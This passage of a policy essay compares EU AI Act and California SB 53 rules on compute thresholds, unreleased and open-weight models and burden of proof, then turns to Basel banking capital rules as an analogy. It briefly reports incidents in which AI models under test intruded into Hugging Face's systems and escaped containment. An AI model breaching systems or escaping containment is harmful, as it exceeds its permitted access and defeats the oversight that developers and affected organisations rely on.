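Suppose one developer, Arden, keeps its dangerous model in-house to speed up its research, while another, Brill, sells a mediocre and harmless one. If the rules cover only released models, Brill has all the systemic-risk duties and Arden has none. Even a developer that sells a small model trained with 10^24 FLOP has more paperwork than Arden.

The advantage is smaller for a company that also sells frontier models, as OpenAI and Anthropic do. Such a company already needs a security programme and a safety framework, and some of that work will also protect its unreleased models. The gap is largest for a company that sells nothing. It may have no duties under the AI Act, and it could also fall outside SB 53's internal-use duties. Those apply only to large developers, and a laboratory funded by investors could train a frontier model without reaching the law's revenue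 threshold. It would still have to report critical incidents, but it would not have to give the state a summary of the risks beforehand.

The remaining burden falls on outsiders. Hugging Face had no say in OpenAI's test, but its security staff had to detect the intrusion, contain it and reconstruct what had happened. Its users also depended on that work. Customers can read a released model's documentation and choose another supplier, but people who could be harmed by an in-house model may not know that it exists.

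Keeping a dangerous model from the public can be the right decision. Huxiu recalls that many people suspected hype when Anthropic held back a model called Claude Mythos Preview, and argues that the summer's incidents showed the danger was real. But if some duties begin only at release, a company can avoid them by withholding a model, even though withholding removes only the risk of misuse by customers. Applying the same security and reporting duties before and after release would remove this incentive without giving companies a reason to release a dangerous model.

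### The case for sparing research

There are good reasons not to extend every duty to unreleased models. Documentation for companies that build on a model is useless if no other company can use it. Developers also train many experimental models that they soon discard, and having to assess each one fully would burden universities and small laboratories most. Some safety research requires researchers to elicit dangerous behaviour deliberately. In the July test, OpenAI had switched off its usual cyber safeguards to measure the models' maximum ability. If such tests brought heavy legal duties, companies would have a reason to run fewer of them and would know less about their own models.

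These arguments support exempting research from most of the paperwork, but they are much weaker against duties to contain a model and report its escape. Pistillo suggests that EU chemicals law may regulate scientific research more lightly partly because the research happens under controlled conditions, where an accident does less damage. The AI Act's exemption for testing does not require controlled conditions. Adding that requirement would leave a university's small experiments alone and require more from a company testing a frontier model's ability to hack, whether or not the company plans to sell the model.

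## Who does the work that open-weight developers are excused from?

The AI Act may place no duties on a developer that keeps its model in-house. It also excuses providers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, from three duties if the licence and published information meet certain conditions (Articles 53(2) and 54(6)). The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk.

### What the exemption removes, and why

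An exempt provider does not have to write technical documentation for the AI Office and national authorities, which normally covers the model's training, testing and evaluation results. The law firm Taylor Wessing also lists contents such as the model's intended tasks, architecture and number of parameters. The provider also does not have to prepare information for companies that build the model into their products. *Article 53* requires this information to be good enough for those companies to understand the model's capabilities and limitations and to meet their own obligations under the Act. An exempt provider based outside the EU does not have to appoint a representative inside it.

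An open-weight provider still has two duties. It must have a copyright policy, which includes finding and respecting rights holders' refusals to have their work used, and it must publish a summary of the training content. If the model carries systemic risk, the provider has the same duties as a closed developer.

In Recital 102, lawmakers gave two reasons for the exemption. Open models can contribute to research and innovation and to growth in the EU economy, and they count as highly transparent if their developers publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use.

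The European Commission does not rely on the second reason for training data. Its guidelines explain that the two remaining duties apply because an open release does not necessarily reveal much about the data or how the developer complied with copyright law. The same reasoning fits test results, since nobody can tell from a model's weights how the developer tested it or which tests it failed. Yet the exemption removes the duty to document this.

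### Which licences qualify

A licence qualifies only if anyone may obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model without paying. The Commission's guidelines go through many common terms:

| Term or practice | Can the exemption still apply? |
|---|---|
| Users must credit the developer | Yes |
| Modified versions must carry the same licence | Yes |
| The licence bans uses that would seriously endanger public safety, on proportionate and non-discriminatory terms | Yes |
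| The developer sells optional support or a premium version | Yes |
| Research or non-commercial use only | No |
| Companies above a certain number of users need extra permission | No |
| Academics use the model free and businesses pay | No |
| The model is available only on the developer's own site, with paid access or advertising | No |
| Users must hand over personal data for purposes other than the model's security | No |

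Meta's licence for Llama 2, a 2023 language model, fails this test. Fortune (2023) reported that any organisation with more than 700 million monthly users had to ask Meta for a separate licence, and that nobody could use Llama 2 to improve other large language models. The ban on improving other models protects Meta from competitors, so it is hard to defend as a safety measure. The user limit affects only a few large companies, but a provider loses the whole exemption if its licence withholds even one right.

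A small maker of hospital software will never have 700 million users, so a licence like Llama 2's barely limits it, but the same clause legally entitles the company to documentation for any model the Act covers. In August 2026, Meta released a 30-billion-parameter model under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence, with no user limit or list of banned uses, according to Futurum Group's *Meta Reopens Its Models*. The new terms give software companies more freedom, but they also put Meta in a position to claim the exemption.

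Such licences are common. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open-source software, reports in *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* that half of the ten most-used models in a Mozilla report carry a licence it has approved.

The developer must also publish the model's input and output types, its capabilities and limitations, and the technical means of building it into a system. Doing this properly covers part of the work that the exemption removes. However, this information only has to enable people to use the model, whereas ordinary documentation has to help a company comply with the law.

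### A hospital triage tool

Suppose an American developer trains a model with 2 × 10^24 FLOP and releases it under Apache 2.0. A second company fine-tunes it on medical text with 10^22 FLOP and publishes the new weights. A third uses those weights in a program that reads emergency patients' descriptions of their symptoms and suggests whom to treat first, and sells the program to a hospital.

The original model counts as general-purpose but is below the systemic-risk threshold. The fine-tuner used 0.5% of the original compute, far below the one-third threshold. The fine-tuning could still be substantial. If the model has 70 billion parameters, the fine-tuner's 10^22 FLOP is enough to train it on about 24 billion tokens, for roughly $7,000 in chip rental at Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices. The triage company is the provider of a high-risk system, because the Act lists emergency patient triage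 among the high-risk uses.

The table compares the open release with selling access through an interface, where customers send requests to the developer's servers and never receive the weights.

| Duty | Who holds it after the open release | Who would hold it with a paid interface |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for authorities | Nobody | The developer |
| Information for system builders | Nobody, apart from the basic information the developer must publish to qualify | The developer |
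| Representative in the EU | Nobody | The developer has to appoint one |
| Copyright policy and data summary for the original model | The developer | The developer |
| Documentation and data summary for the fine-tuning | Nobody | Possibly the developer, if the fine-tuning ran on its service |
| Evaluation for large-scale risks | Nobody, unless the Commission designates the model | Nobody, unless the Commission designates the model |
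| Risk management, testing and documentation of the triage tool | The triage company, from December 2027 | The triage company, from December 2027 |
| Human oversight when the tool is in use | The hospital, from December 2027 | The hospital, from December 2027 |

The triage company has the same duties in both cases, but after the open release it must meet them with less information. For example, it needs to know whether the tool underestimates how urgently older patients, or people who describe their symptoms in a second language, need care. With a paid model, it could ask what limitations the developer had found. If the developer refused to answer, the company could complain to the AI Office, because the Act gives that right to companies that build on general-purpose models. An exempt developer can withhold the same information without breaking any rule.

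The triage company also benefits from the open release because it can run as many tests as it likes, keep the same version for years and process patients' records on the hospital's own computers. It can also give the original and the fine-tuned model the same test cases to see what the fine-tuning changed. But the company has to pay for the tests and employ someone who can design them.

The fine-tuner can remove these advantages. Under the Commission's guidelines, an open licence must let people redistribute modified versions on closed commercial terms, unless the licence requires them to keep the same terms. The fine-tuner could therefore keep its new weights secret and sell access to them. It would still be far below the one-third line, so it would not have to document the model. The triage company would then have neither the documents nor the weights that are supposed to replace them.

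The remaining duties are harder to enforce without a representative. If a developer has no copyright policy, the AI Office has to pursue a company that may have no office, staff or assets in the EU. This will come up often, judging by traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. Eight of its ten models with the most traffic in August 2026 had open weights, and Chinese companies built seven of those eight, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026).

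### What open-weight developers actually publish

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on whether openness brings transparency. It scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what each discloses about its flagship model and how that model is used. Two researchers scored every answer separately and agreed on 89%. Five of the companies had released the weights of their flagship model.

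On these scores, the five open-weight developers averaged about 50 points and the other eight about 35. IBM, with a record 95, accounts for most of the difference, and the other four open-weight developers averaged about 39. AI21 Labs, an Israeli start-up, scored 66. But DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta, which Wan and colleagues count among the most influential open developers, averaged only about 30. The scores by topic are more useful for judging the exemption:

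| Share of questions answered | IBM | AI21 Labs | DeepSeek | Alibaba | Meta | Anthropic (closed) | OpenAI (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic facts about the model | 100% | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% | 25% | 0% |
| Properties of the training data | 100% | 0% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Risks | 100% | 60% | 20% | 0% | 20% | 60% | 60% |
| Measures against those risks | 80% | 60% | 20% | 0% | 0% | 80% | 80% |
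| Safeguards for use in products | 100% | 100% | 0% | 40% | 80% | 100% | 100% |

Lawmakers were right about the model's architecture, since all five open-weight developers did well on that topic. A developer that publishes the weights has little reason to hide how the model is put together. The three most influential open-weight developers disclosed much less about risks than Anthropic and OpenAI did. DeepSeek's zero in the last row would matter to the triage company, because that topic includes guidance on responsible use and recommended protections against attacks.

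These scores cover only public information, so they probably understate what closed developers tell paying customers in private. DeepSeek and Alibaba did not submit reports, so the researchers had to search for their disclosures, some of them in Chinese, and may have missed a few. But the gap on risks is too wide for missed disclosures to explain all of it, and an exempt developer has no duty to privately tell system builders anything it has not published.

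None of the 13 companies disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. If a developer advertises a high score on a medical exam, the triage company cannot tell whether the questions were in the training data. Mozilla checked sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the description of training data required by the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI.

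### The cost of missing documents and the cost of writing them

When information is missing, system builders repeat each other's work, like the dry cleaners in Kaplow's example. Suppose a proper test report would cost the developer €100,000, and without it each company that builds on the model spends €20,000 to find out the same things. The exemption then raises the total cost if more than five companies build on the model. Companies that skip the tests pass the risk on to people such as the hospital's patients.

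The Mozilla report includes a survey of 1,411 developers about their difficulties with open models. High computing costs were the most common answer, at 27%, while 26% had concerns about security, privacy or compliance, 18% had trouble evaluating or comparing models, and 17% named insufficient documentation or learning resources. Poor documentation is a common problem but not the main one, and the documentation answer covers tutorials as well as test reports. Compliance worries were about as frequent among developers who had stopped using open models as among those who still used them, so they do not seem to drive many people away.

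Ending the exemption would burden small developers most. At Heim and Koessler's prices, renting chips for the final training run of a model just above 10^23 FLOP costs about $70,000. Lawyers, technical documentation and a paid representative in the EU could easily cost as much. A developer that gives its model away has no customers to pass the expense on to, and it might decide not to release the model in Europe. The triage company would then have neither the model nor its documentation. Non-commercial developers would have no duties with or without the exemption.

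Good figures on the cost of documentation are hard to find. Mills (2026), in *AI Regulation Draws Fire From EU AI Act Rules*, reports a trade association's estimate that small firms directly covered by European and British rules lose €160,000 to €453,000 a year. That estimate covers delayed launches under regulation in general, so it is a poor guide to the cost of documentation, and the association has an interest in a high figure. The transparency index suggests a more modest burden. Companies had four weeks, or up to six on request, to answer its 100 questions, and seven did so.

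For a larger developer, the expense is small compared with what it already spends. IBM reported to the index that its Granite 3 model with 8 billion parameters cost about $10 million in total, including $2 million for the final pre-training run. But the exemption depends on openness, regardless of size. Alibaba and Meta can claim the same relief as a start-up with five employees, even though they could write a test report for many thousands of system builders at little cost relative to their budgets.

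### The 2026 dispute over open weights

In July 2026, the argument moved from paperwork to whether governments should allow some open models at all. The Chinese company Moonshot had released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American ones, and US officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open models. Dozens of technology companies responded with an open letter on 24 July, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). By early August the letter had 235 signatories, with OpenAI among the later ones, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026).

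The letter, published as Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), argues that open weights increase competition, free customers from dependence on one supplier, and let companies and universities build on advanced models without training their own. The signatories concede that developers lose control of weights once they release them and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse, but they argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that closed models can also fail or leak in ways outsiders cannot detect. They want safeguards "tied to real and demonstrated harms" and oppose premature restrictions.

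Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered on 27 July in a post that Anthropic published. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban, and he called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that banning American businesses from using open models would not stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. But he considers open models potentially riskier than closed ones, because it is very hard to apply guardrails or monitor use, and nobody can withdraw the weights. He proposed mandatory safety testing before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and no such testing for less capable ones from start-ups and universities. He also supported tighter controls on chip sales to China and action against large-scale distillation.

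Both sides have commercial interests. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, and Microsoft and Amazon rent out those chips, while Anthropic sells access to closed models. The signatories also include companies that build products on other companies' models, such as the coding service Replit, whose president told Fortune (2026) that a ban would set an awful precedent. According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban and decided against it.

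Both sides rejected a ban and disagreed mainly about who should find out whether an open model is dangerous, and when. The signatories expect a broad community of researchers to examine models after release, which is close to the reasoning in Recital 102. Many people can do this work, but nobody has to, and the transparency index suggests that the most influential developers give them little information on risks. Amodei would require someone to test the model before release. He doubts that wide access always helps defenders more than attackers. His main example is biology, where a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while vaccines take years to make and distribute. The letter offers no evidence against this worry, since its argument about defenders concerns cybersecurity.

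For the most capable models, the stronger argument is for testing before release, because a mistaken release cannot be undone. Open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months on the measurements Mozilla cites, so a dangerous ability found in a closed model could soon appear in one that anyone can download. A useful test would also have to cover versions with their safeguards removed. Deciding which models are capable enough to need the test is harder, and a compute threshold would have the weaknesses already described.

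The EU already applies part of Amodei's principle, because providers of systemic-risk models get no exemptions for making them open. But one of the Commission's strongest powers, ordering a provider to recall a model from the market, can do little about copies people have already downloaded.

Neither side's proposal would help the triage company much. Its model would probably be considered too weak for Amodei's tests to apply, and the letter includes no request for documentation. The company could still ask for test results in its contract with the fine-tuner, if the fine-tuner wants its business. It has no such leverage over a developer whose weights it downloaded.

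## Who has to prove that the simple measure is wrong?

When a compute threshold puts a model in the wrong group, somebody has to show the mistake. Under the AI Act, the provider does this for a model above 10^25 FLOP, and the European Commission does it for a model below. Brill, the hypothetical developer of a mediocre model above the threshold, would have to show that its model does not belong there. Corby, whose efficient and dangerous model is below the threshold, can wait for officials to build a case. California's law has no procedure for correcting either mistake in an individual case.

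### The provider's case above the line

Article 52 gives a provider two weeks to notify the European Commission after its model crosses the threshold, or after it learns that the model will cross. In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission expects providers to estimate their compute before the main pre-training run, since they have to reserve the chips by then. The provider must state the figure that triggered the notification and explain how it arrived at that figure. A provider whose estimate is below the threshold doesn't have to notify the Commission, but it should keep monitoring its compute for the rest of the model's life.

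The provider can use the notification to argue that its model is an exception. Brill would argue that its model lacks "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A provider whose model has them can still argue that it presents no systemic risk, but the Commission does not accept existing or planned safeguards as a reason. Arden, whose model is dangerous, could not leave the class by adding strong filters, though the filters would count towards its duty to reduce risks. This is sensible, because if filters let a provider leave the class, the provider would no longer have to check that they worked.

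The provider must supply the evidence, and the Commission asks whether the provider's arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question, so a model stays in the class if doubt remains. Providers should submit test results, or forecasts if they have not finished training. The Commission also strongly advises them to describe the model's architecture, size, data and training methods. Officials consider how far the model exceeds the threshold, so Brill, at 2 × 10^25 FLOP, has an easier case than a developer at 10^26. Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission must send the provider a draft decision, hear its reply and give it access to the file.

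The extra duties continue while the Commission considers the provider's arguments. If it accepts them, the duties end on the day it informs the provider. The provider must notify again if the facts behind the decision change substantially, and the Commission can still designate the model later on other grounds.

### When a rebuttal is worth the expense

The guidelines set no deadline for the Commission's decision, and a slow decision could make a rebuttal pointless. Suppose the extra duties cost Brill €3 million, spread evenly over three years, and preparing the evidence costs €1 million. If the Commission accepts the arguments after six months, Brill pays €1.5 million in total and saves half. If acceptance takes two years, Brill saves nothing. Since the Commission may reject the arguments, Brill needs at least a 40% chance of success to break even on average if the decision takes six months,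 and 50% if it takes a year.

Brill could reduce the expense by reusing evaluations it has to carry out anyway. However, much of the compliance work comes before release, and Brill cannot recover what it spent on that work through a later decision.

If a provider fails to notify, the Commission can still designate the model and can fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum fine is €15 million for any company with a turnover below €500 million, so it is largest relative to turnover for small developers.

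The Act allows a rebuttal only "exceptionally", which suggests that lawmakers expected few rebuttals. They could become more common, though. If Kumar and Manning's forecast is right, most models above the line will be well behind the leading models by the end of 2028. The Commission treats "most advanced" as a level that rises over time, so providers could reasonably argue that their models fall short of it. Each provider would still have to make the argument separately, and officials would have to answer each one.

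A model that was among the most advanced at release but has since fallen behind is a harder case. If the Commission designated the model under the criteria for models below the compute threshold, the provider can ask for a reassessment after six months, provided it has new reasons. The guidelines describe no such request for a model that entered the class because of its compute.

### The Commission's case below the line

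Corby may already have the extra duties under Article 51, which puts a model in the systemic-risk class if it has high-impact capabilities, whatever its compute. But the Commission's guidelines require notification only for models that cross the compute threshold and for large modifications of systemic-risk models. Corby would have to classify its own model, and the Commission has not yet specified the tests for doing so. Corby also has little reason to conclude that its model is in the class, because the extra duties would cost it money.

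The other route is designation by the Commission, either on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise on enforcement. The Commission must consider the criteria in Annex XIII, which include the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, the compute or its estimated cost, and the types of input and output. Recital 111 adds the number of business and end users, as well as the model's autonomy, scalability and access to tools. The Commission says in its answers to common questions that autonomy or tool use can be decisive.

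Several of these criteria are proxies too. Annex XIII presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. Companies can download an open-weight model without registering, so even a very popular one might never meet this test. The number of parameters would also make a small, efficient model like Corby's look less risky, and the compute threshold already misses models of that kind.

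| | Model above 10^25 FLOP | Model below 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to act first | The provider, by notifying | The Commission or the scientific panel |
| What the case must show | Arguments that manifestly call the presumption into question, or that the model presents no systemic risk | Capabilities or impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models |
| Who holds most of the evidence | The provider | The provider |
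| When the extra duties start | When the model crosses the line | When the Commission informs the provider of the designation, unless the model already had high-impact capabilities |
| What happens if nobody makes a case | The duties apply | In practice, no extra duties |

The provider knows the most about the model, whether the model is above or below the threshold. Giving the burden of proof to the party with the information usually takes the least work, and the Act does this above the threshold. Below it, the burden falls on officials who may not know that the model exists. They can ask for a provider's technical documentation, but an open-weight provider that qualifies for the exemption does not have to write any.

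The timing has also favoured developers of models below the threshold. The Commission has been able to designate models since August 2025, but it could not demand information from companies or test their models, as it would normally need to do to collect evidence, until August 2026. The scientific panel did not exist until June 2026.

### Staff and first requests

The AI Office unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the enforcement powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The New York Times later put the AI safety unit at about 40 people (cited in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). The 2025 counts by Epoch AI and by Kumar and Manning imply that the Commission might have to consider roughly 170 models between 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP for designation, or nearly five for each member of the evaluation unit. Some of these models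 are not on the EU market, and many are plainly harmless. But the total has grown since 2025, and the AI Office also has to supervise the providers of models above 10^25 FLOP and investigate incidents.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. The lawyer Andreas Mätzler, whose firm acts as the EU representative of AI providers, describes them in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about their additional duties. Mätzler infers that the AI Office expects providers to have already taken the first step in classification by checking whether their models count as general-purpose or systemic-risk. The AI Office has also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on models. These could help it find a model like Corby's, since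 a customer or an employee may notice a dangerous ability before any official does.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told Euractiv in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the Commission's safety questions covered protection against model theft, access for outside evaluators and monitoring after release. More than 30 companies also had to explain how they comply with copyright rules. Virkkunen said the Commission had not sent the safety questions to every provider, because it had already been in close dialogue with some of them.

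The guidelines anticipated this kind of difference. A provider can sign the code of practice, a set of voluntary commitments for meeting the Act's duties, and the Commission will then mainly check whether it keeps them. A provider that does not sign has to show that its own methods are adequate, for example by comparing them with the code point by point. It may also get more requests for information and for access to its models because the AI Office knows less about its work. The code is therefore a second default that moves the burden of proof. Signing is less work for most companies, but a company with a better method has to do extra work to demonstrate it. Virkkunen did not disclose whether the companies that received requests had signed.

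By September, after the summer's incidents, a Commission spokesperson had said that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases, as Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. The scientific panel held its second regular meeting in November. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that panel members had contributed questions to the requests sent to OpenAI and Anthropic about models that escaped containment, and it mentions no qualified alert.

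As of early December 2026, there was no public record of the Commission designating a model below the line or deciding on a rebuttal. Outsiders cannot tell whether no provider has tried to rebut the presumption or the Commission has settled such cases in private. If it has accepted any rebuttals, other developers cannot learn from them what evidence is enough.

This assumes that the Commission knows which models are above the compute threshold. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell point out that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. The signatories want the EU to build the capacity to verify compute figures and evaluation results. Checking compute would be more urgent for classification, because a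 false figure below 10^25 FLOP removes both the notification and the presumption, and officials then have to discover the model on their own.

### California's fixed line

Brill has no right of rebuttal under SB 53. Under the definitions in the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), a foundation model above the compute line is a frontier model even if its developer can prove that it is harmless. This matters little to a small developer, because its short public report would take less work to write than any rebuttal. It matters more to a large frontier developer, whose duties are heavier.

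An early version of California's vetoed bill SB 1047 would have let a developer determine for itself that its model qualified for a "limited duty exemption", according to the California Legislature's summary. An Assembly committee proposed removing the exemption. Self-certification would have cost Brill the least, but a careless Arden could have used it too.

SB 53 also gives no official the power to designate a model that falls below the threshold. Anyone who thinks Corby's model needs regulating has to persuade the legislature to change the definition for everybody. New York and Illinois use nearly identical definitions, so developers there are probably in the same position.

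### Who may change the number

Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the EU threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. It would do so through a delegated act, a measure that the Commission adopts under powers granted in the law and that Parliament or the Council can block. The Commission's consolidated text still set the threshold at 10^25 FLOP on 27 July 2026, just after the EU had amended other parts of the Act. No proposal to change the figure was public by early December.

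The article lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to change the threshold, but does not specify whether to raise or lower it. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because they let dangerous models stay below it. More efficient hardware is a reason to raise it, because it makes compute cheaper and so brings more ordinary developers above the threshold.

Changing the threshold would also change who has to prove what. If the Commission raised it to 3 × 10^25 FLOP, Brill would no longer need a rebuttal, and officials who suspected its model would have to build a case under Annex XIII. If the Commission lowered it below 10^24, Corby would have to notify the Commission and argue against the classification. The threshold matters most for models that nobody has assessed well, because their classification depends on it by default.

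California gradually moved the power to update its legal definitions away from regulators. SB 1047 would have had a state agency update its definition of a covered model by regulation every year. Early drafts of SB 53 gave a similar power to the Attorney General, but amendments replaced it with annual recommendations from the Department of Technology, according to the California Assembly. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* points out that the legislature has to adopt any change. This makes elected lawmakers accountable for every extension of the law, and companies are less likely to face a sudden change. It also delays updates, and in the meantime better algorithms keep bringing more capable models below the threshold.

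The department had published no recommendations by early December, a month before the first are due. According to a bill analysis from the California Legislature, the Office of Emergency Services will also begin publishing anonymised annual summaries of the incident reports it has reviewed. Reports are compulsory only for models above the threshold, so the summaries will contain little evidence about the models that the threshold misses.

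## What happened when banking rules relied on simple measures?

Banking has much better evidence than AI on what simple measures of risk miss, because regulators have used them since the 1980s and economists can compare them with the losses that followed. Regulators first sorted loans into a few broad classes. They later let large banks measure risk with their own statistical models, and American lawmakers used a bank's size to decide how strictly regulators should supervise it.

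Most of these rules determine how much capital a bank needs. Capital is mainly shareholders' money and retained profits. It absorbs losses before depositors lose anything, so a bank with more capital can survive more bad loans. Banks tend to want less capital than is good for everyone else, because their shareholders collect the profits from risky lending while depositors, taxpayers and the wider economy bear part of the losses when a bank fails.

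### The loan classes of 1988

In July 1988, a committee of bank supervisors from twelve countries agreed Basel I, the first international standard for bank capital. *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards* (Basle Committee, 1988) gave international banks until the end of 1992 to hold capital worth at least 8% of their risk-weighted assets. To calculate this minimum, a bank multiplied each loan by a weight for its class, added up the results and took 8% of the total.

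| Loan of 100 to | Weight | Capital needed |
|---|---|---|
| A private company | 100% | 8 |
| A homebuyer, fully secured by a mortgage | 50% | 4 |
| A bank in an OECD country | 20% | 1.6 |
| The government of an OECD country | 0% | 0 |
| A bank outside the OECD, for more than a year | 100% | 8 |
| A government outside the OECD, in foreign currency | 100% | 8 |

The committee acknowledged that the weights involved "broad-brush judgements", but it preferred them to a plain ratio of capital to total assets because such a ratio would discourage banks from holding safe assets.

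The weights gave banks a reason to favour some borrowers. With 8 of capital, a bank could lend 100 to companies, 200 to homebuyers or 500 to OECD banks. Favouring homebuyers made sense, since mortgages had a record of very low losses in most countries. But a bank needed as much capital to lend to a very sound company as to a struggling one, and the struggling one paid more interest. Critics soon complained that a bank could take more risk within a class of borrowers without adding capital.

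OECD membership was an even cruder measure of risk. Turkey belonged to the OECD in 1988 and Singapore did not, so a long-term loan to a Singaporean bank needed five times as much capital as one to a Turkish bank. The committee had also considered a split between domestic and foreign borrowers, but banks in the rich countries that wrote the rules overwhelmingly favoured a list of approved countries, and the extra burden fell on borrowers outside it. The zero weight for governments also understated risk. Banks needed no extra capital to hold the bonds of several eurozone governments, and banks that held them suffered when those governments ran into trouble in 2009 and 2010.

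### How banks kept the risk and avoided the capital

The clearest evidence that banks exploited the classes comes from *Securitization without risk transfer* (Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez, 2013), which examines conduits, separate companies that banks set up to buy mortgages, business loans and other debts. A conduit typically bought debts that would take three to five years to repay, and paid for them by selling its own short-term debt, mostly to money market funds. Every few weeks it sold new debt to repay the old. The funds considered the short-term debt safe because the bank guaranteed it.

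The capital a bank needed depended on the type of guarantee. If it promised to repay the funds whatever happened to the conduit's assets, regulators treated the assets as the bank's own and required the full 8 per 100. If it gave only a liquidity guarantee, a promise to cover a temporary shortage of buyers for the debt, regulators required nothing at first, and 0.8 per 100 in the United States from 2004. A liquidity guarantee was supposed to lapse once the conduit's assets were in default. But banks defined default so that it would almost always come after the short-term debt had matured and the funds could take their money out. The bank therefore carried nearly all the risk of the loans with at most a tenth of the usual capital.

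Several findings suggest that the capital rule was an important reason banks set up conduits. Conduit growth stalled in late 2001, when American accounting authorities began reviewing such arrangements after the collapse of the energy company Enron. It resumed after regulators made the lenient treatment permanent in July 2004, and conduit debt reached $1.3 trillion by July 2007. Spain and Portugal required the same capital for conduits as for ordinary loans, and their banks set up none. Among large American and European banks, those with less equity relative to their total assets issued more debt with liquidity guarantees, but not more with full guarantees, which saved no capital.

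The profits also suggest that conduits were worth running only because the rule understated their risk. By a rough calculation, banks earned about 0.1% a year on conduit assets, while holding full capital against them would have cost about 0.4%.

In August 2007, the money market funds became worried about mortgages and stopped renewing the debt. Investors with liquidity guarantees recovered everything, and only 2.5% of all conduit debt defaulted by the end of 2008. The losses fell on the banks, which had set aside almost no capital for them. Acharya and colleagues estimated these losses at $68 billion to $204 billion, assuming loss rates of 5% and 15% because the real ones were not public. Bank shareholders bore the first losses, and the public bore much of the damage from the financial crisis that followed.

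The official measure had also become less informative. A bank's risk-weighted capital ratio was only weakly related to its use of conduits, because conduits kept that ratio looking healthy. Conduit use was strongly related to the plain ratio of equity to total assets, which Basel I had treated as inferior. Other researchers found that the plain ratio also predicted banks' share returns better during the crisis. Acharya and colleagues refer to Goodhart's law, which holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once authorities use it for control. The plain ratio remained more informative partly because banks had done less to manage it.

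### More precise measures from the banks' own models

Regulators tried to fix the problem of broad loan classes with Basel II, which took effect in Germany in 2007. A bank could now use its own models, once supervisors had approved them, to estimate each borrower's probability of default, and it needed less capital for loans to safer borrowers. This should have been an improvement, since capital requirements now depended on estimates of each borrower's risk instead of a few crude classes.

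Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, tested the estimates with the German central bank's register of large loans. Only 45 of the 1,603 banks in their sample adopted the new approach, but these banks made about half the loans. They moved their loans to it in stages, as supervisors approved each model, so the same bank had some loans whose capital depended on its estimates and, at the same time, others whose capital did not. A company might also have loans of both kinds from different banks, each of which estimated that company's chance of default within a year.

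For the same company in the same year, banks' estimates of default risk were 22% to 29% lower when those estimates determined the bank's required capital. At the median estimate, this cut the capital required for every 100 of unsecured lending from about 6 to 5.2. In every year from 2008 to 2012, companies whose loans counted under the new approach defaulted more often than the banks had predicted. For the same banks' other loans, the predictions were about right or slightly too pessimistic, so the recession cannot explain the whole gap.

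Banks underestimated risk most where doing so saved the most capital. The formula reduced capital fastest for the borrowers that looked safest, and the errors were largest there:

| Estimated chance of default | Actual defaults compared with the estimate | Capital per 100 from the estimates | Capital per 100 from actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | About 9 times as high | 1.9 | 6.1 |
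| 0.1% to 0.4% | 4.5 times | 3.9 | 7.8 |
| 0.4% to 1.1% | 2.7 times | 6.7 | 9.4 |
| Above 1.1% | 1.2 times | 13.5 | 14.3 |

By a rough calculation, capital based on actual defaults would have been €34.7 billion (76%) higher. The comparison of estimates for the same company is stronger evidence because it rules out differences between borrowers. Banks with less capital to spare also gave lower estimates for the same company than better capitalised banks did.

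The banks charged higher interest on the loans with lower risk estimates, which suggests they knew these loans were riskier. Behn and colleagues could calculate interest rates for only a small share of the loans, but the pattern held even for loans to the same company in the same year. The problem was worse for loans that banks made after the reform, perhaps because loan officers had less reason to record bad news that the accounts did not show. The study did not find that banks had simply lowered the figures on old loans.

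The register could also fill up with optimistic estimates without anyone meaning to mislead, because the bank whose model is most optimistic about a company may offer it the best terms and win its business. Behn and colleagues cannot rule this out, but they think the interest rates are evidence that it isn't the full explanation. The rules may instead have stopped banks from correcting bad models, but the gap between required capital and actual losses was wider where banks had more freedom to estimate other parts of the formula.

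Large banks gained most from the reform. Adopting the approach required an expensive risk-management system and years of data, which small banks could not afford. Banks that adopted it increased their lending by about 9% relative to those that did not. But among the adopters, the biggest banks underestimated default less than the smaller ones. Borrowers with low default estimates got more credit, and Behn and colleagues did not try to weigh this benefit against the greater risk of bank failures, which the public shares.

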